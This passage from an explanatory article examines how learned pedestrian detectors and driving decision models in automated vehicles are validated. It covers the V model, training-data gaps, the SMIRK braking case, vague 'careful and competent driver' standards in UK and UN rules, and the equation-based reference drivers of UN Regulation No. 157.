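# Validating learned perception and decision models in autonomous systems: vague human standards and opaque classifiers

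## What validation asks of a system that learned its behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task in the physical world without a person controlling it. Some, such as the driverless trains of London's Docklands Light Railway, have run safely for decades. Those trains run on protected track under a signalling system, and their engineers could write down in advance nearly everything the trains would have to do. Cars on public roads do not operate in such controlled conditions. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes the newer machines as working in complex, changing or only partly observable surroundings, towards objectives that people can define only in part. People cope well with loose goals. For example, someone driving from York to London fills in the details on the way. When a machine drives, its developers must either settle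 those details themselves or leave them to the machine.

Developers mostly leave a system's rules to machine learning, in which a program derives them from data instead of getting them from a programmer. An automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive a vehicle with no human driving) usually has a learned perception model, a learned decision model, or both. The perception model turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, walking left. The decision model chooses what the vehicle does next. Drones and weapons that select their own actions have the same two parts.

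### Specification, verification, validation and certification

A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough that someone can judge whether a given behaviour meets it. Engineers usually write it as a list of sentences containing the word "shall". "The train shall not move while a door is open" is usable because anyone watching the train can tell whether it complied. *System Verification*, an engineering text, gives the useless example of a product that "shall work well and last a long time", for which nobody can devise a test. An engineer who has to write the test alongside the requirement discovers this problem immediately.

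Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. NASA describes it as proving compliance with each "shall" statement by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation means checking that the system and its specification serve the real need in the real setting. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", wording that *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats.

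A system can pass verification and still fail validation. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses the example of the word "pedestrian", which the Merriam-Webster dictionary defines as "a person going on foot". A detector built to that definition could satisfy its specification but fail to detect a person in a wheelchair. Verification would not reveal the fault, because the fault is in the specification.

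Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system may be used, based on evidence. Most of that evidence comes from verification and validation, so a gap in either leaves a gap in the evidence for certification.

### The V model

Safety engineers traditionally arrange this work in a V, with time running from left to right. The US Federal Highway Administration gives a simple version in its *High level SE Process Overview*. Going down the left side, engineers record what the people affected by the system need, then turn those needs into requirements. They design and build the system at the bottom, then test it and finally validate it going up the right side. Dashed lines between the two sides show that the tests check the system against the requirements and that validation checks it against the needs.

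In larger projects the left side has more levels, with requirements for the whole vehicle, each subsystem and each piece of software, and every level has its own tests opposite it. If a test fails, an engineer can trace the failure back to a written requirement, and from there to the hazard the requirement was meant to control. The motive is also economic because, as the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes, an error found late costs far more to fix than one caught while the requirements are still on paper.

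ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronics and software, follows the V model. It assumes that engineers can fully specify each component's behaviour and can check each step down the left side of the V against the step above it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) spell out this assumption in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, crediting earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues. Specifying and checking ordinary software this way is demanding but possible.

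### How a classifier is trained

A learned classifier is a program that assigns labels such as "pedestrian" to inputs, using rules fitted to example data rather than written by hand. To make one, developers collect images, and people label the objects in them, typically drawing a box around each one. The developers then choose a neural network, which is a very long calculation that multiplies and combines the pixels' brightness values using adjustable numbers called weights, and produces a score for each possible label. At the start the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are useless.

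Training changes the weights. For each example, a formula called the loss function turns the gap between the network's output and the human label into a number, larger for worse mistakes. An algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over. The weights number in the millions or billions, and no person sets any of them individually. With N examples, where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, f the network and L the loss function, training tries to make this average small:

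(1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A safety assessor cares instead about the average loss over all the inputs the system will meet in use. Nobody can calculate this average, because nobody has all those inputs. Developers estimate it with a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. If the network also does well on these, it has learned something more general than the images it trained on.

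The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test set resembles the conditions in which the system will be used. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, observe that developers normally split one collection of data into training and test sets, so the two look alike. How either set relates to actual use is then unknown or assumed. A difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used is called distribution shift. For example, a network that learned stop signs from clear photographs will recognise them less reliably in harsh weather, and testing it on clear photographs will not reveal the problem.

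### A braking rule and a pedestrian detector

A small research system shows how all this affects the V. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and published it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* with its code, data and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). SMIRK's operating domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to run, is deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. The system is partly hand-written software and partly learned.

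The hand-written part calculates whether a collision is close. Radar gives the distance to an object and the speed at which the gap is closing, and dividing the first by the second gives the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image on for checking. The rule fits in a line of code and shows where the behaviour changes, so a tester knows to try distances on either side of that point. With the gap closing at 15 metres per second, an object 59 metres away is 3.9 seconds off and must trigger the check, while one 61 metres away is 4.1 seconds off and must not. The four-second figure can also be debated. Borg and colleagues took it from an earlier system, then validated it on a small scale by comparing it with braking distances at various speeds.

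The learned part is a neural network that looks at the camera image and reports whether the object is a pedestrian. It does have written requirements. Its accuracy must reach 93 per cent for pedestrians within 80 metres, it may miss no more than 7 per cent of them within 50 metres, and it must place them to within 50 centimetres. A tester can check every one of these figures. But all of them use the word "pedestrian", and none gives a rule for telling a pedestrian from anything else. The word gets its content from the examples. In SMIRK's case these came from the simulator's catalogue of human figures: men and women in casual or business-casual clothes, boys in jeans and a sweatshirt, and male road workers. The list has no girls in it and nobody in a wheelchair. One further requirement, that the component reject false positives which do not "resemble the training data", refers the reader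 to the data outright. (A runtime monitor, a separate component that watches a running system and intervenes when it crosses a limit, does that job.)

Another requirement is implicit in the loss function used for training. Somebody has to decide how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to brake for one who is not there, and more images will not settle this. The *White Paper* rates a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and needless braking as major. Borg and colleagues took needless braking more seriously, judging that it could kill and that the driver would have no chance to counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed. Both positions are defensible, and they would produce different detectors from the same data.

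### Training data in place of requirements

Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner described the general problem in their 2016 paper *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, which is better known for its estimate that testing alone would take on the order of a billion hours. In the V model, each test on the right side checks a requirement on the left. A learned component has training data in place of those requirements, so testers have nothing to check its learned behaviour against. Inspecting the data is a poor substitute because images alone don't show what the dataset should cover, and a reviewer can easily miss the absence of a rare but important case.

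Salay and colleagues added a year later that training cannot count as verification either. A trained model is correct "by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so its agreement with that set proves very little. They also softened the argument by noting that a broad requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can still be written down and traced to a hazard, as can requirements for the data. SMIRK's developers, for example, wrote nineteen data requirements. The V is therefore missing its middle stages, but some of it remains.

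The argument still holds. In 2025 the National Academies still described the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples, always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input, and concluded that engineers need to change the V model. They added that in practice an assumption of smoothness fills the gap, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way.

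Engineers have tried to restore the left side. Kuwajima and colleagues propose treating the test data as the requirements and the training data as the design. In their example, developers first decide the mix of conditions, with 40 per cent of the test data from fine days, 30 per cent from fine nights and the rest from rain. They then set a target for each condition, such as recognising 90 per cent of pedestrians on a fine day and 85 per cent on a fine night. The National Academies suggest that separate teams draw up data requirements independently, and treat agreement between the teams as a sign that the requirements are valid. Both ideas improve on splitting whatever data is available, but neither supplies the missing definition. Two teams that both picture a pedestrian as someone walking will agree on the same incorrect requirements.

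In perception, developers turn to learning largely because they cannot fully define what the system must recognise. The *White Paper* gives the example of an engineer who replaces "pedestrian" with "person" to include wheelchair users, then looks up "person" and finds "human", which is no easier to specify. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a definition based on legs, torso, arms and head, and points out that each of those would need its own definition in terms of pixels. Partial rules do exist. Salay and colleagues mention that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which is enough to reject some false detections. They also recommend that the standard could require conventional programming for any function engineers can specify completely, which would leave learning for the functions they cannot.

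When no rule defines correct behaviour, people use human performance as the standard. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry starts with the instruction "Return only images that contain stop signs", which is easy to state but gives a developer no definite target. Berry completes it by adding "as well as a human would".

### Two separate difficulties

The human standard is vague, and the network that has to meet it is hard to understand. These are separate problems, though people discussing autonomous systems often treat them as one.

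Vagueness concerns what the system should do, so it can affect even simple programs. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left as soon as they can, without cutting in. A programmer could implement this as "move back once the gap behind reaches 20 metres". Anyone can read that line and predict exactly what the car will do, but they can't show that moving back at 20 metres doesn't count as cutting in.

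A model is opaque when a person cannot follow its workings well enough to predict or justify its outputs. This can happen even when the model's goal is exact. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had an exact goal, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Yet nobody could work out the reason for a particular move from the weights of its networks.

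Engineers who catalogue the faults of learned components treat vague standards and opaque classifiers as separate problems. Kuwajima and colleagues list the lack of a requirements specification and the lack of interpretability as distinct defects, and Salay and colleagues discuss "non-transparency" separately from problems with training sets. The distinction matters because fixing one problem does not fix the other. An assessor might have a tool that shows a pedestrian detector responds to legs, but that would not settle whether a child on a scooter should count as a pedestrian. Even if everyone agreed that the child counts, the assessor would still need to find out whether the network was responding to the child or to the painted crossing underneath. The National Academies describe a real mistake of this kind, in which a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background,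 although everyone involved knew what a bear was.

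## Working out what "as reliable as most humans" requires

Developers can aim for Berry's requirement to find stop signs "as well as a human would", or for the looser "as reliable as most humans". But a tester must settle six things before using either standard, because a system can pass under one set of answers and fail under another. The tester must decide which humans are the benchmark and at what task, and what counts as a failure and in which conditions. They must also decide whether the system has to match people only on average or also in the cases it handles worst, and how sure they need to be that it does.

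### Choices the phrase leaves open

Drivers differ so much that whether a system counts as reliable can depend on which humans it is compared with. The average driver is a composite that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a much more selective benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The department had asked for evidence in 2025 and received 80 responses. In its summary of those responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), one respondent wanted a comparison with professional drivers of similar-sized vehicles. Another questioned whether anyone could identify careful and competent drivers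 to use in a comparison.

The standard depends just as much on the task. Someone looking for a stop sign in a photograph can zoom in and take a minute, while a driver may get only a glance through a wet windscreen. A detector that matches the driver may be much less reliable than the person with the photograph. The task can also include more than steering and braking. Some respondents expected a careful human driver to check that passengers have fastened their seatbelts, judge their own fitness to drive and notice defects in the vehicle.

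An assessor must also decide what to count, because police-recorded collisions, insurance claims, injuries, near misses and broken traffic rules can rank the same two drivers differently. A car that brakes hard whenever its software has low confidence may seldom run into anything, but other cars will often run into it, so it would look excellent if only at-fault crashes were counted. Near misses are more frequent than crashes and would give the assessor more data. However, one respondent pointed out that near-miss data for human drivers usually don't exist, so there would be nothing to compare the car's near misses with.

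### Illustration A: a year without a crash

Suppose that drivers average 0.05 crashes a year, or one every twenty years, and that all of them run the same risk. (The figures here and in the next illustration are invented.) Each driver then has about a 95 per cent chance, e^(−0.05), of getting through a year without a crash. Most humans therefore have no crashes in a given year, and a system "as reliable as most humans" over one year must have none either. If the benchmark is the average driver, the system may average up to 0.05 crashes a year.

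The two readings can lead to opposite verdicts on a very good system. A company with 1,000 cars, each ten times safer than the average driver, should expect five crashes a year. An assessor who compares each car with the average driver would easily pass the system, but one who treats the shared software as a single driver would have to fail it, because most drivers go a year without a crash.

The standard also depends on the length of the period. Over 14 years, each driver can expect 0.7 crashes, and just under half of drivers will have none. Most humans will then have had a crash, so even though nobody is driving differently, the literal standard relaxes from no crashes to one.

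A year without a crash is also poor evidence. A system twice as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a crash for a year, and a system ten times as dangerous would have about a 61 per cent chance. Whoever writes the standard therefore has to specify how confident the assessor must be that the true crash rate is low enough, because "as reliable as most humans" doesn't include a confidence level.

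Real drivers differ in risk, which widens the gap between "most" and "average". If 80 per cent of drivers have 0.02 crashes a year and the other 20 per cent have 0.17, the average is still 0.05. A system with a rate of 0.05 would match the average driver but crash two and a half times as often as most drivers.

### Illustration B: motorways and cities

Crash rates depend heavily on where people drive. In this example the system is worse than human drivers on both kinds of road, but it does most of its driving on the easier kind.

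| | Crashes per million miles, motorway | Crashes per million miles, city | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1 | 5 | 50% | 3.0 |
| System | 1.2 | 6 | 90% | 1.68 |

The average human crash rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0, and the system's is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.68. The system's overall rate is 44 per cent lower, yet it crashes 20 per cent more often than humans both on motorways and in cities. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can arise without any intent to mislead, because developers sensibly start with the operating domain their system handles best.

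The remedy is to compare the system with human drivers under the same conditions. If the humans had also done 90 per cent of their miles on motorways, their average would have been 1.4, and the system's 1.68 would have shown up as 20 per cent worse. This comparison needs human crash rates for each condition, but several of the department's respondents complained that human statistics are not broken down by operating domain. Splitting the data further, by weather or time of day, makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer crashes in each category.

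A system could also reduce total casualties while increasing them among particular groups, such as motorcyclists or wheelchair users. Respondents worried that perception models would fail to identify people with mobility aids or guide dogs, and that sensors might miss children because they are short. Of the 59 who answered the question, 85 per cent wanted a safety principle on equality and fairness. Anyone who shares these concerns has to reject a standard based on averages alone, even one carefully adjusted for the roads.

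### Equal error rates, different errors

An automated fleet could match human error rates in every condition and for every group and still differ in how its errors are distributed among individuals, which those rates do not show. Suppose human drivers fail to notice 1 per cent of pedestrians, more or less at random, and the fleet also misses 1 per cent, but always the same people. If 100 pedestrians each cross in front of 100 vehicles, there will be about 100 misses in 10,000 crossings in either case. The human drivers' misses will be spread across the pedestrians, averaging about one each, while the fleet's will all involve one pedestrian whom every vehicle fails to detect.

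Some of the department's respondents warned that automated vehicles vary less than people and so "might be consistently wrong in certain scenarios". Vehicles in a fleet that all run the same weights repeat a mistake wherever the same situation comes up, whereas a human driver's lapse is limited to that driver on that day.

Researchers who compare human and machine vision have a measure for whether two observers fail on the same images, called error consistency. They show both observers the same set and record how often the two agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate observers will agree most of the time by luck alone, so the formula subtracts that:

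κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Say a person and a network each mislabel 5 images out of 100. Both are 95 per cent accurate, however many of those errors they share. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent of the images. If they mislabel the same five, they agree on every image and κ is 1. If they share two errors, they disagree on six images, so agreement is 94 per cent and κ is about 0.37. If they share none, κ is about −0.05.

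Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced the measure in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They found that convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, agreed strongly with one another on which images they got wrong, but agreed with people little more than chance would produce. A year later, Geirhos and colleagues tested a wider range of models in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision*. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the distorted image sets but still made different errors, although training on much more data often narrowed the gap. The two papers show that a model can match human accuracy and still make errors unlike people's. Because both used still pictures of everyday objects and are old for this field, they don't show how large the difference is in a car on sale today.

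It matters whether a network fails in the same situations as human drivers, because people have spent a century adapting roads to human mistakes. Road workers wear reflective jackets because drivers see badly in the dark, and parents teach children to be careful near parked vans because drivers cannot see round them. If a network fails in other situations, nobody can add similar safeguards until someone discovers what those situations are.

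### The careful-and-competent standard in British law

British lawmakers have had to put a version of the human standard into law, and driving law already contained one. A motorist commits careless driving by driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. When the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed the rules for automated vehicles, they consulted on three possible standards. A vehicle might have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver.

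Each candidate settles some choices and leaves others open. "Safer overall than the average human driver" specifies a population and implies a statistic, but a company could meet it in the way Illustration B describes. The standard of a driver who causes no fault accidents provides a measure of failure, but it is very strict if it applies to a whole fleet, since even the excellent company in Illustration A would probably cause an accident eventually. The competent and careful driver standard describes how someone ought to drive but gives no number. The Department for Transport reports that everyone who replied agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. In January 2022 the Commissions recommended that legislation should require the Transport Secretary to publish a standard.

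The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 took up that recommendation. Before authorising a vehicle, the Transport Secretary must decide whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with them than without them.

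A system can meet one of these aims and fail another. If automated taxis drove as well as careful people but mostly carried passengers who would otherwise have taken the train, they would meet the first aim but increase the number of crashes. One respondent suggested that very cautious automated vehicles might provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively.

The government set the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, then published its draft statement for consultation on 17 June 2026. It had asked for a definition of "careful and competent" in 2025, but reported that "no clear definition" emerged. Most respondents listed behaviours, such as smooth control and anticipating hazards. A few objected that the phrase is not an objective measure. Some of them added that case law cannot supply an absolute standard for careful driving because it has never fixed one for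 careless or dangerous driving. Members of the public at six workshops held for the department also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, but supported it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average.

Several respondents wanted a higher standard, arguing that machines have better sensors and do not get distracted. The department declined, partly because nobody had defined or measured what "higher than careful and competent" would mean. That is true, but the department says nobody has defined "careful and competent" either. Its other reasons are stronger. A higher standard would go beyond the international rules and could delay vehicles that might already save lives. The department cites Waymo, the American robotaxi company, whose cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, though it cautions that one operator's record may not apply to others or to Britain.

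### Ten behaviours and no number

Because people describe careful driving in terms of behaviour, the department did the same in its ten draft principles. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control at all times, respond to hazards proactively, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. It should improve road safety for everyone, interact safely with other road users and the emergency services, and operate only within the limits of its design. Its developers should consider the territory where it will run.

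The principle on territory narrows the standard most. Any comparison with human drivers must use comparable locations and circumstances, which rules out the calculation in Illustration B. It must also represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, which partly specifies which humans count. The principle on road safety for all excludes "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so an average improvement alone is not enough, although somebody will have to decide when an increase is disproportionate.

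Elsewhere, the draft requires a vehicle to respond to hazards with "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action". All three adjectives are open to interpretation, so a tester would need a separate requirement for each one. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, the trade body for transport technology, calls the draft a sensible foundation but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements alongside it.

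The department also reasons that if automated vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers and road safety will improve. This inference from behaviour to results is plausible for human drivers, but an assessor can watch an automated vehicle drive smoothly and lawfully for an hour without learning how it would respond to a type of pedestrian who did not appear.

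One respondent and one workshop participant proposed a numerical standard instead, such as requiring vehicles to have x per cent fewer collisions than human drivers or to perform like the safest y per cent of them. In Illustration A, the safest 95 per cent all have the same record for the year, so the second formula would need data from a long period or a measure other than crashes. The department rejected the idea for three reasons. Deployments in Britain are too small to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark is hard to set, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably, which undermines local comparisons. Collision figures also arrive after the event, so the Transport Secretary would not have them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

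These are good reasons for not making a crash rate a condition of entry. They are weaker reasons for having no number at all, because the Act also requires the Transport Secretary to assess the whole fleet's performance every year, and that assessment can draw on collisions that have already happened. Some respondents proposed this approach, in which assessors would judge the quality of the engineering before deployment and compare crash records with those of human drivers once enough data exists. The draft sets no safety outcomes beyond the two aims in the Act.

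It also leaves out explainability, the ability to give reasons for what a vehicle did. The department had proposed in 2025 to leave this out, along with cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring. Of the 61 respondents who answered, 61 per cent agreed with its approach and 26 per cent disagreed. Those who wanted a principle on explainability argued that people will not trust a vehicle unless they understand why it acted as it did, and that without such a principle it would be harder to oversee safety decisions and to check that vehicles treat groups fairly. The department still thinks both explainability and cyber resilience belong elsewhere. It names the document that sets out its approach to cyber security but does not name one for explainability.

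The omission follows naturally from a standard based on behaviour, since an examiner can judge a manoeuvre without knowing the reason for it. But the principles therefore address only one of the two difficulties in validating a learned system. They loosely describe what the vehicle should do and do not cover whether anyone can tell why it does it.

The consultation ran until September 2026. According to the Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the final statement will go to Parliament for approval in 2027, so the ten principles are still a draft.

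### The competent and careful driver in the UN rules

The same phrase, with its adjectives reversed, appears in the first UN rules for vehicles that do all the driving. A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but they are not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

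The draft regulation that the British department quotes requires "as a general concept" that an automated driving system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". UN News shortened this to a "competent human driver", which is a different standard, because someone who drives skilfully while reading messages is competent but not careful. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, an account by the law firm Shoosmiths, keeps both adjectives.

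At a meeting in March 2026, one of the drafting group's chairs explained that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The drafters did not mean the clause to work as a test, so its meaning depends heavily on the guidance that will accompany it.

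Britain proposed wording for that guidance at the end of May, and a revision was discussed in July. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises both. Under the May wording, the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, allowing for national differences. It could use a reference driver (a mathematical model of a human driver, used to decide which crashes a human would have avoided) or assess behaviour, as the British principles do. The July revision adds that manufacturers may combine approaches and that "no single approach is presumed better". It also asks that any data about human drivers be appropriately selected, processed and interpreted.

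A manufacturer that follows this guidance must write down its choices, so an authority can question them, which is an improvement on the phrase alone. But two manufacturers can make different choices, and the guidance gives the authority no reason to prefer either. One might model an attentive driver's reaction time and count the crashes that such a driver would have avoided. Another might have trained examiners score the car's behaviour. Both could then say that their cars are as safe as a competent and careful driver, but the claims would not be comparable.

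The guidance may also arrive after the regulation it explains, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date. In a paper submitted in September 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identified inconsistencies in the regulation itself, including requirements that have no matching provision for assessing them.

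### Whether the defence of open standards carries over to machines

Regulators have good reasons to leave a standard open. If they had written detailed rules for automated cars ten years ago, they would have based them on the sensors and software of the time, and manufacturers would still have to follow them. A fixed list of tests also encourages companies to design for those tests. Open wording covers situations that no legislator imagined, which is why a court can decide that a motorist drove carelessly in circumstances the law doesn't mention.

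A short driving test works tolerably well for people because it samples a few skills and the examiner can infer the rest from what human beings have in common. The British practical test involves about 40 minutes on the road, and its eyesight check consists of reading a number plate from 20 metres. The examiner does not check whether the candidate can recognise a wheelchair user, a child in a Halloween costume or a man carrying a ladder, because anyone who can read the plate and has grown up among other people will recognise all of them. Candidates also know what a collision would do to them and want to avoid it.

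Nobody can infer a learned perception model's untested abilities in that way. Consumer Reports (2026) told the US road safety regulator that, in a survey of 2,130 American adults, 59 per cent strongly supported and another 20 per cent somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver would. The idea is reasonable, but the test could not resemble the human one. SMIRK's developers trained their pedestrian detector on a catalogue with no wheelchair users in it. A perfect score on male road workers would be very little evidence of how well it detects wheelchair users, and the research on error consistency gives no reason to expect it to miss the same things a person would.

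The same objection applies to proposals to adapt the human driving test. One respondent wanted automated vehicles assessed on the 27 driving tasks that learners must pass. The agency that runs British driving tests has worked with the country's vehicle approval body to adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. A vehicle that fails such an assessment clearly should not be on the road, but a pass shows only that it can do the tested tasks in the places where it was tested, which is less than the same pass shows about a person.

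Even for people, the driving test is only part of the system for ensuring safety. Respondents pointed to the department's Cohort 2 study, which found that new drivers became significantly safer in the months after passing. A test can show that someone is competent on the day, but whether they later drive carefully depends on experience and the threat of penalties. Machines have an advantage here because they do not drink or get bored, although some respondents noted that limited computing power can cause similar lapses in machines.

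A machine's test also doesn't have to be short. An assessor can run the same software through the same crossing thousands of times in simulation, changing the light, the weather and the pedestrian, which no examiner could do with a learner driver. This is the best reply to the objection, but it requires somebody to choose which pedestrians and weather to include and how many failures to allow. Those choices amount to the detailed specification that the open standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

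Judging incidents afterwards carries over better to automated vehicles. The British department expects its ten behaviours to help decide whether a vehicle in a collision met the standard, and one finding could lead to a correction across a fleet, whereas a conviction corrects one driver at most. But a court can ask a motorist what they saw and why they did not brake. Japan warned in October 2026 that systems which use one AI model for the entire driving task give limited visibility into their decisions and make the root cause of an accident hard to find, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A tribunal could still rule that such a car drove badly, but it would have trouble saying which other situations the ruling should cover.

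An open standard also needs an independent party to apply it. Examiners and courts judge motorists, and under the UN regulation an approval authority reviews the manufacturer's case. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly steps in once the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports accepts comparison with a human driver as a general concept but argues that it is insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers could certify against and the regulator could check. It also wants independent assessment of manufacturers' safety claims, because otherwise only the company that built the car would decide, before deployment, whether it drives like a competent and careful person.

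## Turning the human standard into a requirement that can be checked

Engineers have turned parts of the human standard into requirements that a tester can check. For decisions, UN regulators wrote equations describing how a careful driver brakes, and an automated car must avoid the collisions that this imaginary driver would avoid. For perception, researchers in Canada measured how far an image can deteriorate before people stop recognising what is in it, then required machines to cope with the same deterioration. Both approaches give a definite pass or fail, so testers can also find out where the requirements are wrong.

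### A careful driver written as equations

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which is older and narrower than Regulation No. 185, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along a motorway but can ask the person at the wheel to take over. It allows speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex explains that a collision is preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it. The annex provides two reference drivers for judging this when another car cuts in, when the car in front changes lane and reveals an obstacle, and when the car in front brakes suddenly.

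The simpler reference driver always takes the same time to react. When another car cuts in, this fixed-delay driver follows four rules:

1. Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds.
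4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², an emergency stop, and stays there.

Suppose an automated car is closing on a slower car at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when the slower car drifts past the 0.375-metre limit. The fixed-delay driver uses up 11.5 metres of the gap while reacting (10 × 1.15 seconds) and about 9.5 metres more while braking (roughly 5.5 as the brakes build up and 4 at full strength), for a total of 21 metres. If the gap was 22 metres, the driver matches the slower car's speed with a metre left, so the collision was preventable and the automated car has to avoid it. If the gap was 20 metres, the driver hits the other car at about 14 km/h, and the collision counts as unpreventable. The manufacturer still has some duty then, because the regulation separately requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can.

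These rules settle several choices that "as reliable as most humans" leaves open. The human is an attentive driver, the task is braking, and a failure is a collision. A tester compares the car with the driver one cut-in at a time, so a good record in easy traffic can't make up for a crash in a preventable case.

The values in the rules are harder to defend than their form. In the example above, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time moves the boundary between preventable and unpreventable by a metre. Yet Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation gives no source for its values. A document from Japan's car manufacturers does supply some of the background.

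### A driver who anticipates

The fixed-delay driver either does nothing or brakes hard. Real drivers often ease off early when they suspect a car is about to pull out, so that no emergency develops. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) designed the annex's other reference driver to do the same. They used fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "the gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value from 0 to 1.

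The fuzzy driver begins with a sideways check. It asks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, will reach the automated car's path before the automated car has gone past:

sideways gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + lengths of both cars) / closing speed + 0.1 seconds

If so, the fuzzy driver checks the gap ahead with two calculations. The cautious calculation assumes that the other car might suddenly brake as hard as it can. As the gap shrinks from comfortable to unsafe on that assumption, braking rises from nothing to 4 m/s². The emergency calculation assumes that the other car keeps its speed. If the gap is too small even then, braking rises from 4 to 6 m/s². The driver takes 0.75 seconds to respond in both cases.

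The regulation's formulas show how early this driver acts. If the automated car is doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the other car 20, the fuzzy driver starts to brake gently when the gap is about 110 metres, brakes at 2 m/s² at 90 metres, and reaches 4 m/s² at about 71 metres. The emergency calculation takes over only below 20 metres. The sideways check is easy to satisfy at long range. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, the gap ahead is 90 metres and the sideways gap is 1.5 metres, the other car has ten seconds to reach the automated car's path, so a drift of more than 15 centimetres per second is enough to set off braking.

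The two reference driver models can give different results for the same event. In the earlier example, the fixed-delay driver could not avoid a car that cut in 20 metres ahead. The fuzzy driver has no separate perception time and needs only about 18 metres, so it could prevent the collision. The regulation doesn't specify which model to use, only that "guidance can be taken" from either.

Mattas and colleagues compared four driver models using recordings of real traffic. They found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of situations counted as unpreventable, which makes the standard stricter for manufacturers. They judged the fuzzy driver the most suitable, and regulators included it in the proposal to amend the regulation.

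### The reference drivers in real near-crashes

That comparison used everyday driving on German motorways, where emergencies are rare, so Olleja and colleagues tested both reference drivers on 38 real near-crashes. The events came from SHRP2, an American study that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers for two years. In each, a slower car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time.

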